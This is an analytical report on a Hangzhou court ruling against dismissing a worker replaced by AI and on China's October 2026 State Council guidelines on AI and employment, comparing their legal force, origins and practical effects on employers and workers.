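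The ruling can also be read as applying existing dismissal law to a new technology. The definition of a major change in objective circumstances dates from 1994, and Beijing courts were rejecting outsourcing and reorganisation as grounds for dismissal in 2019, before today's language models existed. A court could have decided Zhou's case the same way without considering the government's employment policy. In Guangzhou, Judge Chen Shiyuan's test for a major change still made it possible for employers to win. A judge carrying out a national policy against AI layoffs would have had less reason to allow that.

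The law was not fully settled, which weakens this second reading. Shanghai courts had accepted several kinds of reorganisation that Beijing courts rejected, so a judge in Hangzhou had some room to choose. Policy may have influenced that choice, although there is no direct evidence that it did.

The two readings are easier to reconcile if we treat the judgment and its publication as separate decisions. Zhu describes Chinese courts as carrying out Party policy within current law. Existing law is enough to explain why Zhou won, but not why the court chose his case from the many it had decided and released it before a national holiday. Policy explains that choice better. The court presented the set of cases as protecting AI companies too, so the policy was not simply to favour workers.

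The similar decisions in Beijing, Hangzhou and Guangzhou do not help show which reading is correct. Judges would reach similar results whether they were following the same policy or applying the same statute to similar facts.

Shanghai offers a better test because its courts have accepted outsourcing as a major change in objective circumstances. If they continued to do so but began to reject dismissals caused by AI, a policy on AI would be a more likely explanation than the general law on reorganisations. If they treated AI replacement and outsourcing alike, that would favour the second reading.

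Researchers could also compare judgments from before and after December 2025, when the government began to publicise AI cases. They would need to include judgments that no court had promoted, and to compare employers that made similar offers to their workers. If workers began to win a larger share of AI cases, without a similar rise in other reorganisation cases, that would suggest that policy had changed how judges decide.

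## What the October 2026 guidelines ask for

The October 2026 guidelines set out the government's policy on AI and jobs. The General Office issued them with the State Council's approval, as document 29 of 2026, and addressed them to provincial-level governments and to the ministries and agencies under the State Council. Several of the 18 tasks concern companies, but the guidelines are not addressed to companies.

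| Area | Tasks | Main subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Creating jobs through AI | 1–4 | AI industries, small firms, start-ups, new occupations |
| Employment-friendly adoption of AI | 5–7 | Human–machine collaboration, limiting displacement, risk assessment |
| Skills | 8–9 | University courses, training programmes |
| Employment services | 10–12 | AI in job services, help for displaced workers |
| Rights and social security | 13–15 | Working conditions, flexible workers, pay |
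| Monitoring and response | 16–18 | Data, research, emergency plans |

Job creation comes first, and much of the document promotes AI. The General Office encourages eastern regions to develop core AI industries, and wants central and western regions to take on related work such as labelling data and making smart devices. It also wants faster recognition of new occupations such as AI trainer. Only six tasks (6, 7, 12 and 16 to 18) deal mainly with job losses. The General Office says it aims to slow or ease (减缓) displacement, but does not promise to prevent it.

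### Where to use AI first

Task 6 gives priority to using AI in jobs that employers struggle to fill and in dangerous conditions. In labour-intensive industries, the General Office calls for a steady and cautious approach to how widely, intensively and quickly AI spreads, to minimise harm to workers.

The advice does not name the industries or say who should restrain a company that moves too fast. Zhang Ying (2026), in *人工智能就业风险审查*, a commentary for Internet Law Review, describes scope, intensity and pace as adjustable settings, not orders. A local government could follow the advice, for instance, by subsidising robots for a mine before robots for a shoe factory.

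The priority for labour shortages can conflict with the caution about labour-intensive industries. Beijing News's *国务院部署应对AI替岗* (2026) cites Lou Lingtong, who manages a robotics company in Zhejiang, as saying that the clothing industry constantly needs to replace workers who retire or leave. A clothing factory could cite this shortage as a reason to automate quickly, while a local official could cite the factory's large workforce as a reason to go slowly. The factory could satisfy both concerns by using robots only to fill jobs that people had already left.

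The call for caution may also miss many of the workers most at risk. In *AI时代稳就业要做好两个“加法”* (2026), a commentary in Science and Technology Daily, Yuan Zhenshan argues that AI is affecting office workers in standardised jobs first, including jobs that many graduates start in. Yuan cites a Tsinghua University report that puts the replacement rate at 92% for legal document assistants and 87% for junior programmers. Neither occupation belongs to what people usually call a labour-intensive industry. The rates are presumably estimates of how much of the work AI could do, since actual job losses have not been that high.

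### The unemployment buffer period

In the most discussed sentence of task 6, the General Office encourages companies to explore an "unemployment buffer period system" and, when they introduce AI on a large scale, to tell affected workers in advance and help them move to other work. The term had never appeared in a national policy document before, according to Economic Daily's *AI时代如何平衡创新和就业* (2026).

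In the Chinese sentence, the verb "encourage" (鼓励) covers everything that follows, so early notice, help with changing jobs and the buffer period are all voluntary. The wording is weaker still for the buffer period, which companies are only encouraged to "explore" (探索), a word Chinese policymakers often use for ideas they want to try out before settling the details.

Here the General Office has left nearly all the details open:

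- how long the period lasts
- whether the worker stays employed during it, and on what pay
- whether the company, the government or the unemployment insurance fund bears the cost
- whether it includes the 30 days' notice under Article 40
- how many jobs AI must affect before its introduction counts as "large-scale"

The cost of a buffer period could vary greatly depending on when the company announces the change. Suppose a company gives the work of 24 customer service agents, each on 10,000 yuan a month, to AI. A three-month buffer period on full pay would come to 720,000 yuan in wages. If the company announced the change three months before switching the system on, the buffer would cost it little because the agents would still be doing useful work. If it announced the change afterwards, it would pay 720,000 yuan for almost no work. A company that volunteers for a buffer period therefore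 has a strong reason to give notice early.

Beijing News reports that a woman surnamed Guo, from Guangdong, negotiated something similar with her employer, a company that sold short dramas abroad. She corrected subtitles that AI had translated, until the company gave both tasks to AI to save money and abolished her job. She persuaded it to let her stay for a month while she looked for another job. One month is no longer than the notice period for a lawful dismissal under Article 40, so a buffer period of that length would add little to existing law unless it came on top of the notice or brought other help.

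Training helps workers only if there are jobs at the end of it. Yuchen, a customer service agent with nearly ten years' experience at the online retailer JD.com, became an AI trainer and now corrects the answers of the company's automated system. JD.com told reporters that it had helped several thousand customer service staff make such moves. Zhang Ying describes a much larger JD.com programme for manual workers, announced in June 2026, to send 700,000 front-line staff to vocational schools to learn robot maintenance and repair. Maintenance is expected to provide only about 10,000 jobs, or one for every 70 people trained.

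Companies may still have a reason to offer training voluntarily. Zhang Junbin's China Youth Daily article *“短暂的安静期”* (2026) cites a survey by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Among employees whose companies gave training when they introduced AI, 89% said AI had raised productivity, compared with 69% where there was no training. These figures are employees' opinions, and companies that train their staff may also be better managed in other ways, so the training may not explain the whole difference.

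A buffer period does nothing for people shut out by a hiring freeze, because the company may have no affected employee to notify.

### Employment risk assessment

Task 7 addresses government agencies more directly. When they review a proposed use of AI in a "market access" field that could cause a large employment shock, they are to assess the employment risk. The relevant departments must also arrange support for workers who have to change jobs. For AI projects in other fields, agencies should assess the risk "in light of actual conditions" (结合实际), which lets them decide when an assessment is worthwhile.

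"Market access" presumably refers to fields that companies need official permission to enter. If so, the firmest instruction in task 7 would not cover much of the everyday use of AI. A company does not normally ask the government before buying software to answer customers' emails, so agencies have no review to add an assessment to.

Zhang and Fan write that officials are to assess job risks before approving high-impact projects. But the General Office does not tell officials to reject or change a project if the assessment finds serious job risks. It also does not list industries or set a threshold for a "large" shock. Beijing News cautions against reading task 7 as a new approval requirement for every AI project. Zhang Ying still considers task 7 the most significant part of the document, because detailed rules could later make the assessment a real obstacle to approval.

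Tiantai, a county in Zhejiang, for example, had assessed 13 major projects by the end of November 2025, according to Beijing News. The developer first submitted its own assessment. The county's labour officials then reviewed the number and stability of jobs, workers' incomes and their protection at work, and could call in outside experts.

One project needed specialists in AI data modelling, whom the county lacked, so officials began to look at training. They postponed another, a platform for running a virtual power plant, partly because it would create too few local jobs and partly because the company had trouble registering in the county. An assessment can therefore delay a project even without a formal veto. But Tiantai was assessing major projects in general. An assessor of AI also has to estimate how many existing jobs a project would remove.

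That estimate can be difficult. Suppose a warehouse wants to install robots, hire 15 technicians and cut 80 packing jobs. The net loss is 65 jobs, but local workers lose 80 if the technicians all come from another city. The result also depends on timing, because the packers may lose their jobs a year before the company needs technicians.

A company's own figures may be unreliable too. Zhang Ying gives the example of a team of ten whose work three people can do with AI. If the company lets the other seven go and cites reasons such as poor performance or reorganisation, an assessment based on its own declarations will miss the connection with AI. Companies that are honest about AI would then face more scrutiny than those that hide its role. The monitoring described in tasks 16 to 18 could partly correct for this, since payroll data would show the team shrinking whatever reason the company gave.

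### Help for displaced workers and their rights

Task 12 concerns workers who have lost their jobs to AI or may lose them. Local employment services should offer eligible workers career guidance, training, job recommendations and help with starting a business. Insured workers who become unemployed should receive their benefits in full and on time.

Both instructions include the phrase "according to regulations" (按规定), so task 12 relies on existing entitlements. Beijing News lists the main conditions for unemployment benefit: the worker and the employer must have paid contributions for at least a year, and the worker must not have left by choice, must have registered as unemployed and must be looking for work. A graduate who loses a first job to AI after eight months would therefore not qualify. The insurance fund also pays the worker's basic medical insurance contributions while the benefit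 lasts.

The General Office does not explain how officials should decide whether AI caused someone's unemployment. Unemployment benefit does not depend on the cause. But if a local government created special help for people displaced by AI, its officials would need a way to decide mixed cases, such as a translator who lost her job partly to software and partly to falling sales.

Task 13 covers workers' rights, mostly those of people who are still employed. Officials should study how to protect people who work alongside AI, and press companies to respect existing rights to pay, rest and safe conditions. They should also act against abuses of algorithms in personnel management, including discrimination, fake job advertisements and invasions of privacy. The guidelines do not mention the Labour Contract Law, dismissal or severance.

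### Monitoring and emergency plans

Tasks 16 to 18 are meant to help officials notice job losses early. Government departments should share data on AI and employment, build models that track particular regions and industries, and carry out special surveys of how many jobs AI creates and replaces. Jiangsu, a large manufacturing province north of Shanghai, already plans to use industrial electricity use and wage payments as early indicators. If a factory's electricity use stays the same but its wage bill falls sharply, machines may be replacing its workers.

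Under task 18, officials must extend the existing system for preventing large-scale unemployment to cover AI, and prepare emergency plans. This reflects a concern with how many people lose their jobs and with social stability. Ten thousand dismissals in one city within a month would be an emergency under such a system, but the same number spread across the country over a year might not be.

### What legal force the guidelines have

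Zhang Ying classifies the guidelines as an administrative normative document. They rank below laws passed by the national legislature and administrative regulations issued by the State Council. They guide officials in using their powers and money, and courts may refer to them on questions of values. They do not themselves impose new duties on companies, and there is no penalty for ignoring them.

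| Measure | Wording | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|
| Buffer period, early notice, help with moving jobs | "Encourage" | Companies, if they choose |
| Caution in labour-intensive industries | "Steadily and cautiously manage" | Not stated, presumably officials |
| Assessment of high-impact projects in market access fields | "Carry out" during the review | Reviewing agencies |
| Assessment of other AI projects | "Carry out" in light of actual conditions | Agencies, at their discretion |
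| Existing rights to pay, rest and safety | "Press" companies to protect them | Labour officials |

Suppose a company gives its translators' work to AI and tells them only on the day it dismisses them. The translators cannot sue for a buffer period, because the guidelines give them no right to one. They can still sue for unlawful termination under the Labour Contract Law, as they could before October. If the company had promised three months' notice in their contracts, they could also sue under those contracts.

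The General Office tells local governments and central agencies to carry out the guidelines in light of their own circumstances, with labour and planning departments coordinating the work. Officials who ignore the guidelines may have to answer to their superiors. But the guidelines set no deadlines or numerical targets, so superiors may find it hard to show that an official has done too little.

Zhang Ying expects ministries and local governments to issue more detailed rules within one or two years, and advises companies to start recording how each AI project affects jobs and what retraining they provide. The advice is sensible even if the forecast is wrong, because the records could also help an employer in a dismissal case.

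### Where the guidelines came from

Most of the ideas in the October 2026 guidelines predate them. In September 2024, the Communist Party's Central Committee and the State Council published employment guidelines that called for a proactive response to the effects of AI and other new technologies (Zhou, 2024, *Steps taken for evolving job market*, China Daily). The 2024 guidelines also told officials to assess job creation and unemployment risks when planning major policies and projects.

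The State Council applied this idea to AI in August 2025, in its "AI Plus" plan for spreading the technology through the economy. According to Geopolitechs' *China will release policy document on responding to the impact of AI*, the plan called for stronger assessment of AI's employment risks and for steering innovation towards uses that create jobs. These are now the main elements of task 7. The plan also proposed considering employment when setting the level of automation in manufacturing. Hunan's own plan, in October 2025, also called for risk assessments.

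On 27 January 2026 the Ministry of Human Resources and Social Security said it was drafting a document on AI and employment. *China drafts policies to buoy job market amid tech, trade shift* (Li, 2026) reports that the ministry was also preparing a new five-year employment plan. The October guidelines are very probably that document, although the General Office issued them. Issuing them at that level lets the government direct other ministries, including those that review AI projects.

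The phrase "employment-friendly development" entered the government's annual work report in March. In the China Education Daily article *以就业友好型发展夯实高质量就业根基*, Chen Jianlu (2026) explains it as a shift from helping people after they lose their jobs to considering employment when officials plan industries, projects and education. The five-year employment plan followed in June. According to Huang, in *China unveils ‘employment-first’ plan that includes developing new AI-related jobs*, the plan has nine priority areas and includes new AI-related jobs and support for workers who change careers. Unlike the October guidelines, it has measurable goals. A Xinhua interview with the responsible ministries mentions ten main indicators, including urban job creation and the unemployment rate.

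The buffer period is a newer idea. It does not appear in Geopolitechs' account of the AI Plus plan, but Jiangsu included it in employment measures issued in September 2026, a month before the national guidelines. Beijing may have taken the idea from Jiangsu, or Jiangsu officials may have known what Beijing was drafting.

### Why the government acted before a crisis

The planning and labour ministries answered questions about the June plan on the day it became public, but they do not seem to have explained the October guidelines in a similar way. In its brief statement of purpose, the General Office calls employment the most basic part of people's livelihood and says technological progress and industrial upgrading should go together with jobs and better living standards.

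Official figures did not show an employment crisis. In the Economic Daily report *积极构建就业友好型发展方式*, Ao Rong (2026) writes that China created 10.52 million urban jobs in the first nine months of 2026, 87.7% of its annual target, and that urban unemployment averaged 5.2% from January to August. Meanwhile, AI was spreading quickly. Xinhua reports that by the end of 2025, more than 30% of manufacturers with annual revenue of at least 20 million yuan were using it.

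Cai Fang, an economist at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, calls this a "brief quiet period" and argues that governments should use it to prepare. According to Zhang Junbin, Cai reasons that companies adopting AI must first reorganise and retrain their staff, so productivity may stagnate or fall for several years before it rises. But they can cut jobs at once, so workers lose income before there are any gains to share, and weaker spending could damage the economy and delay the gains further.

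International evidence supports the first part of his argument, that large job losses have not yet happened. In an OECD survey of 8,000 companies in 14 countries, 11% of those using AI had cut jobs. AI was the reason in 9% of these cases, or about 1% of all the companies using AI. The survey cannot show whether larger losses will follow, and the 11% might not include companies that stopped hiring without cutting existing jobs.

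Zhang Jie, an economist at Renmin University, also sees the guidelines as a precaution against a sudden shock. He told Beijing Daily's *防范对劳动力市场产生短期巨大冲击* (2026) that workers could adapt by changing industries or learning new skills if AI spread gradually. Zhang Yunming, a vice-minister of industry, was more reassuring. According to The Standard's *AI to drive employment restructure but not disappearance*, he said that restructuring jobs does not mean eliminating them and that earlier technological revolutions had shown the problem could be solved.

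Zhang Junbin and Yuan both write that the aim is to let workers respond earlier, not to slow technology down. That describes the buffer period well, but the General Office also explicitly asks for caution about the pace of AI in labour-intensive industries, and following this advice would slow AI down there. Yicai Global's *China Issues Guidelines to Mitigate AI's Impact on Jobs* (2026) reports that Wei Qijia, a researcher at a centre under the national planning agency, would go further and regulate "unnecessary" displacement that brings no corresponding benefit to society, a test the guidelines do not contain.

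### Jiangsu's first steps

Jiangsu is the clearest example of a province acting on these ideas. Its September measures call for exploring a buffer period in labour-intensive industries, whereas the General Office does not limit the idea to any industry. Jiangsu goes further by also planning to explore a minimum level of human participation in those industries, Beijing News reports, but it has not announced a percentage. If binding, a minimum would restrict automation directly rather than only delay its effect on workers, as a buffer period does.

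The province was still "exploring" the buffer period on 23 November, according to Liu Kang, Ling Junhui and He Leijing (2026) in *安居乐业共美好*, an article from the magazine Banyuetan. They give no length or rate of pay for the period and name no participating company. They do describe an assembly worker surnamed Liu at a new-energy equipment company in Suzhou, which was automating its production line. He worked on the line by day, studied robot adjustment in the evenings and moved to a maintenance job that paid almost 20% more. The article does not report how many of his colleagues made a similar move.

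Jiangsu followed this with a five-year employment plan, dated 22 November and published on 5 December. Officials are to consider employment before issuing major policies, be careful with policies that would clearly reduce it, and include it in their assessments of risks to social stability. The plan lists the June national employment plan as its basis, but not the October guidelines. Jiangsu's officials may have drafted most of it before October, so the plan is weak evidence of what the guidelines have achieved.

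## How the ruling and the guidelines are connected

There is fairly good evidence that the Hangzhou ruling and the October guidelines reflect the same central policy on AI and jobs. There is little to suggest that the ruling prompted the government to write the guidelines, and no sign that the General Office used them to adopt the court's rule as national policy. Reporters have certainly made the connection look closer than it is by mentioning the two together.

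### Whether the guidelines adopt the ruling

The guidelines do not mention the Hangzhou ruling or define a major change in objective circumstances. A definition would have been useful because current law does not make clear whether technological innovation counts as such a change, as Zhang Ying points out in the commentary for Internet Law Review. Labour arbitration comes up only in task 11, where the General Office wants more use of AI in mediating and arbitrating disputes.

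Task 13 comes closest to the subject of dismissal. In it, the General Office tells officials to press companies to respect workers' rights to pay, rest and safe conditions. The list ends with 等, roughly "and so on", so a worker's lawyer could argue that it includes protection from unlawful dismissal. But that would only mean that officials should make companies obey existing law, which would not help a court decide whether replacing someone with AI is a lawful reason for dismissal.

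The guidelines resemble the practical advice that the Hangzhou court published with its decision, since both encourage companies to help workers move to other jobs. But the idea had already appeared four months before the Hangzhou ruling came out, when Beijing's labour bureau published the mapping decision. Scanlon (2026), in *The Political Limits of China’s AI Diffusion Ambitions*, describes that decision as requiring companies to try renegotiation, retraining or an internal move before dismissing anyone.

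Courts do not seem to treat the guidelines as a new rule on dismissal either. The Yantai court published the case of the cashier Kang in November, about a month after the guidelines came out. 水母网 printed two legal provisions with its report: Article 40(3), and Article 87, which sets the double payment for unlawful termination. In the report, a judge also advises employers to redesign jobs, retrain staff and explain changes to them fully. The report does not mention the guidelines, although the judge's advice would have been a natural place to cite them. This is weak evidence, because the court may have decided the case before October.

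### Whether the ruling prompted the guidelines

The labour ministry announced in January 2026 that it was preparing a policy document on AI and employment. The Hangzhou court published its ruling three months later, so the ruling cannot be the reason the government started work on the document. The Beijing decision could have prompted it, since it came out a month before the announcement. But the State Council had called for assessments of AI's employment risks in August 2025, so the government was already considering the subject before either decision came out.

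It is harder to rule out that publicity about Zhou's case changed the document while officials were drafting it. Geopolitechs describes the January plan as an initiative to stabilise, expand and improve employment, with support for key industries. Its description does not mention early notice or a buffer period, both of which appear in the final text. According to Zhang Ying, Zhou's employer did not make clear until arbitration that it had dismissed him because AI could do his work, and early notice could prevent such a delay.

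However, Zhou's case is a poor match for the guidelines in other ways. The General Office encourages early notice when a company introduces AI on a large scale, whereas Zhou's dispute concerned one employee. The outcome of his case depended on a demotion and a 40% pay cut, and the guidelines mention neither. If officials had drafted task 6 with his case in mind, they would probably have included advice on what kind of alternative job a company should offer.

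Global Times' *China issues guidelines to boost AI-driven job creation, mitigate employment displacement risks* (2026) presents the guidelines as in line with the five-year employment plan from June. Xinhua mentions the same plan and the growth of China's AI industry to more than 6,200 companies. Neither of these official media reports refers to a court decision. The drafters may still have considered the ruling, but the order of events is not enough to show that it influenced them.

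The ministry's plan could instead have influenced the Hangzhou court. Xinhua had reported the plan in January, so the court could have known about it when it chose to publish Zhou's case in April. This too is only an inference from the dates.

### Evidence of a common policy

The Chinese government was worried about visible job losses from automation well before 2026. Scanlon describes how taxi drivers in Wuhan petitioned the city in mid-2024 to restrict Baidu's robotaxi service. The authorities then paused approvals of new vehicles and the service's expansion into other cities for several months. An industry representative also told Scanlon that Meituan had limited its use of driverless delivery vehicles because of government pressure to protect its couriers. The Wuhan episode was public, but the Meituan account comes from one person.

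Scanlon attributes these interventions to the government's fear of protests and its reliance on rising living standards for legitimacy. The government also aims for an AI adoption rate of 70% across key sectors by 2027 and 90% by 2030. One would expect a government that wants both to avoid unrest and to spread AI to let companies adopt it while making them treat affected workers better. The ruling and the guidelines are both consistent with this. The court did not stop Zhou's employer from using AI, and the General Office promotes AI in much of its document.

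The ruling and the guidelines also use similar wording. The Hangzhou court wrote that AI should serve "promoting employment and improving people's livelihood", according to The Star. In task 14 of the guidelines, the General Office asks officials to use the gains from AI to protect employment and improve people's livelihoods. Shi Guoqiang, the judge who handled Zhou's appeal, told Zhang and colleagues that capital and employees should share those gains. Task 15 includes the aim that more workers should benefit from technological progress.

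These are standard phrases in Chinese policy documents, so they show only that the judges and the General Office were using the same official language. The June employment plan is much closer to the guidelines. Both open by calling employment the most basic part of people's livelihood, aim to build an "employment-friendly" way of developing the economy, and treat large-scale unemployment as a risk to prevent. Zhang Ying describes the guidelines as a more detailed version of that plan, applied to AI.

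The court and the General Office also both want companies to bear part of the cost of change. The court made Zhou's employer pay more compensation, and the General Office encourages companies to give notice and help people into new work. Zhang Ying defends this approach on economic grounds. Zhang argues that a company that replaces workers keeps the savings but leaves others with the cost of finding them new jobs, the loss in value of their skills and the gaps in their social insurance, so it should pay for the costs it creates.

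The argument fits the guidelines better than the ruling. Compensation for unlawful termination depends on wages and length of service, not on how hard it will be to find another job. A worker with one year's service whose occupation has disappeared gets far less than a colleague with ten years' service who finds a new job within a week. Training and job placement, by contrast, could be directed to the workers who need them most.

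Existing dismissal law is enough to explain why Zhou won, so the evidence of a common policy is mainly relevant to the court's general remarks and its decision to publicise the case.

### How reporters connected them

Reporters mentioned the ruling and national policy together months before the guidelines were issued. On 4 May Li wrote that the ruling came as China was speeding up plans to monitor AI's effect on jobs. By October some coverage of the guidelines cited a precedent-setting court decision in May. Caixin Global's article on the guidelines, by Zhang and Fan, links to its April report on the ruling under "related". The visible opening of the article says that the government wants to move from responding to layoffs towards limiting displacement, but does not attribute that change to a court.

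These accounts describe the events accurately, but a reader who sees the court decision mentioned as background in a story about the new guidelines may assume that one led to the other, or that the guidelines gave the decision national force.

The differences are easier to see in a table.

| | Hangzhou ruling | October guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Who is addressed | Zhou and his former employer | Provincial governments and central government agencies |
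| When it applies | After a dismissal | Mostly before or during the adoption of AI, with some help after a job loss |
| What it requires | The company must pay Zhou compensation | Agencies must assess some projects, and should encourage companies to give notice and help with new jobs |
| What happens on breach | Zhou can ask a court to enforce payment | Companies face no penalty, though officials may have to answer to their superiors |

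### Zhou's case under the guidelines

If the guidelines had existed in 2024, Zhou's employer might have had an excuse not to follow them, because the General Office does not define large-scale adoption and only one supervisor is known to have lost his job. An employment risk assessment would also have been unlikely, because replacing one person who checks a model's answers would hardly cause a large employment shock, and the company probably did not need official approval to do it.

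A company that followed the guidelines anyway would have told Zhou in advance that AI was going to take over his checks. He could have looked for work while still earning 25,000 yuan a month, or trained for another job in the company. Beijing News says extra time is useful only if it comes with jobs to apply for, training the worker can complete, and clear arrangements for wages and social insurance. Liang Zheng, who directs Tsinghua University's centre for AI governance, told the newspaper that training workers while AI is being introduced would help more of them stay with their employers. For Zhou, that would have meant starting to retrain while he was still correcting the model, before the company abolished his post.

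If he had left, local employment services could have offered him guidance, training and job recommendations under task 12. The court could not give him this help. Zhang Ying argues that judgments in individual cases cannot restore a shrinking occupation.

But the company would still have needed a legal way to end his contract. Beijing News points out, in explaining the buffer period, that introducing AI is not in itself a ground for dismissal. With three months' warning, Zhou would have learned about the dismissal earlier, but the warning would not have made it lawful. If he had refused the job at 15,000 yuan and the company had dismissed him for the same reason, he should still have won.

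The table uses the amounts calculated earlier from Zhou's award and adds an invented buffer of three months on full pay. It leaves out training costs and any severance he would have earned during the extra months.

| What the company does | Wages during the buffer | Compensation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dismisses Zhou without a buffer, as happened | None | 573,390 yuan | 573,390 yuan |
| Gives a buffer, then agrees a departure for ordinary severance | 75,000 yuan | 286,695 yuan | 361,695 yuan |
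| Gives a buffer, then dismisses him unlawfully | 75,000 yuan | 573,390 yuan | 648,390 yuan |

The buffer would have saved the company money if it led to an agreement, but would have added to its costs if the company then dismissed Zhou unlawfully. Zhou would have had good reason to ask for more than ordinary severance, since he could hope to win twice the ordinary amount in court. The company would still have saved money with any settlement below 498,390 yuan, and it would have had three more months of his work.

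### Preparing for job losses that courts may not allow

The guidelines and the ruling seem to rest on different assumptions. The General Office calls its proposal an *unemployment* buffer period, which suggests some workers will be out of a job when it ends. Zhang Ying reads the term as an implicit admission that large-scale use of AI will destroy jobs, and that officials no longer assume new technology will automatically create enough jobs of similar quality. But the Hangzhou court held that Zhou's employer could not dismiss him just because AI had taken over his work. If employers cannot dismiss people for that reason, it is not obvious why workers would need a period to prepare for unemployment.

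A job can disappear without an unlawful dismissal, for example through an agreed departure or an economic layoff. A longer buffer would fit easily into the layoff procedure, which already includes 30 days' warning.

Knews' *失业缓冲期首现国家政策文件* (2026), a report from a Shanghai news service, describes the ruling and the guidelines as complementary. It explains that the Hangzhou court secured a minimum of protection after a dismissal, while the guidelines' buffer period is meant to put arrangements in place beforehand. The report describes this as a shift from individual lawsuits to advance planning.

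Yang Fuwei, a law professor at Southwest University in Chongqing, expressed a view consistent with this reading. He told Beijing News that companies with a real need to adjust their business should make proper arrangements for workers through negotiation, transfers and training, and must not use a transfer as a disguised way to force someone out. Zhou's employer would have done this if its offer of 15,000 yuan was meant to make him resign, but the court is not reported to have found that it was.

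The ruling may also give companies a reason to follow the voluntary guidelines. An employer that expects to lose in court has more to gain from an agreed departure, and a worker who has had time and help to find another job is more likely to agree to leave. This is an inference about incentives, as neither the court nor the General Office has described the ruling and the guidelines as working together this way.

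Most experts who have commented since October have discussed the guidelines but not the ruling. Yicai Global quoted four scholars after the release, and none mentioned dismissal law. Liu Enzhi of Tsinghua University, for example, wanted the social security system to provide a stable income during the transition. Such proposals would help people who have lost their jobs whether or not the dismissal was lawful. Zhang Ying's commentary has the fullest legal discussion of the rulings and the guidelines together, but it does not represent a settled legal opinion.

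### Whether following the guidelines could help an employer in court

An employer could try to use the guidelines in its own defence. Zhang Ying advises companies to keep records of AI's effect on jobs and of retraining, and she expects these records to become key evidence in labour disputes. Workers' Daily reported that Wei's employer in Guangzhou lost partly because it lacked such proof, which a company that had followed the guidelines carefully would have.

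This would help the employer show that the contract could not continue and that the talks were genuine, but it would not help much to show the required major change in objective circumstances. Zhang Ying's summary of the rulings can give the wrong impression. According to the summary, a company must at least prove that the job has gone for good, that it has exhausted training and transfers, and that its offer was reasonable. Zhou's employer could have proved all three and still lost, because the Hangzhou court treated its use of AI as a business decision.

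A creative lawyer might use the guidelines to argue that a company adopting AI is responding to a change in its circumstances, rather than simply choosing to save money. The guidelines' title refers to *adapting* to the development of AI, which makes the technology sound like an outside force that companies have to accept. The State Council has also made AI adoption a national goal, so the lawyer could argue that the company was following national policy.

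The argument is unlikely to succeed in Hangzhou or Beijing. The General Office encourages AI in some jobs and urges caution in others, but it does not order companies to replace anyone. A company that announces its plans months in advance also shows that it controls the timing. The announcement makes it harder to claim that the change was unexpected, though it does not prove that the company could have foreseen it when it signed the contract, perhaps many years earlier.

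Compliance could matter more in Shanghai. Suppose an insurer there tells a claims clerk in January that AI will take over her work in July. It trains her for a job in customer complaints at the same pay, but she turns the job down and the insurer dismisses her. A judge who followed the decision against Gui, the data analyst, could accept that the clerk's old position no longer existed, and the months of training would then strengthen the insurer's case. A Beijing court would probably find the dismissal unlawful on the same facts, because it would treat the insurer's use of AI as an ordinary business risk.

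Judges have some discretion when they decide whether an alternative job is reasonable or whether talks were genuine. Zhang Ying expects the guidelines to serve as a "value reference" for courts, and they could have the most influence on these questions. For example, a judge influenced by the guidelines might be less willing to believe that a company negotiated in good faith if it gave the worker no warning or help, even though the worker had no legal right to either.

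Early notice is also risky for the employer, because it gives the worker written evidence that AI is the real reason for the change. Zhang Ying warns of a perverse incentive, because a company that openly attributes job cuts to AI may do worse in court than one that blames poor performance or a reorganisation.

That warning is partly right, but giving a different reason for a dismissal does not make it legally safe. An employer that cites performance has to prove that the worker was incompetent and remained so after training or a transfer. One that cites a reorganisation usually has to rely on Article 40(3), as Zhou's employer did. A company gains more from not mentioning AI if it plans to let contracts expire or negotiate departures, because it then needs no ground for dismissal and no court is likely to ask about AI. A worker who does not know that AI is behind an offer to leave may also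 accept less money. Early notice would strengthen that worker's bargaining position, so some companies have a reason not to give it while it remains voluntary.
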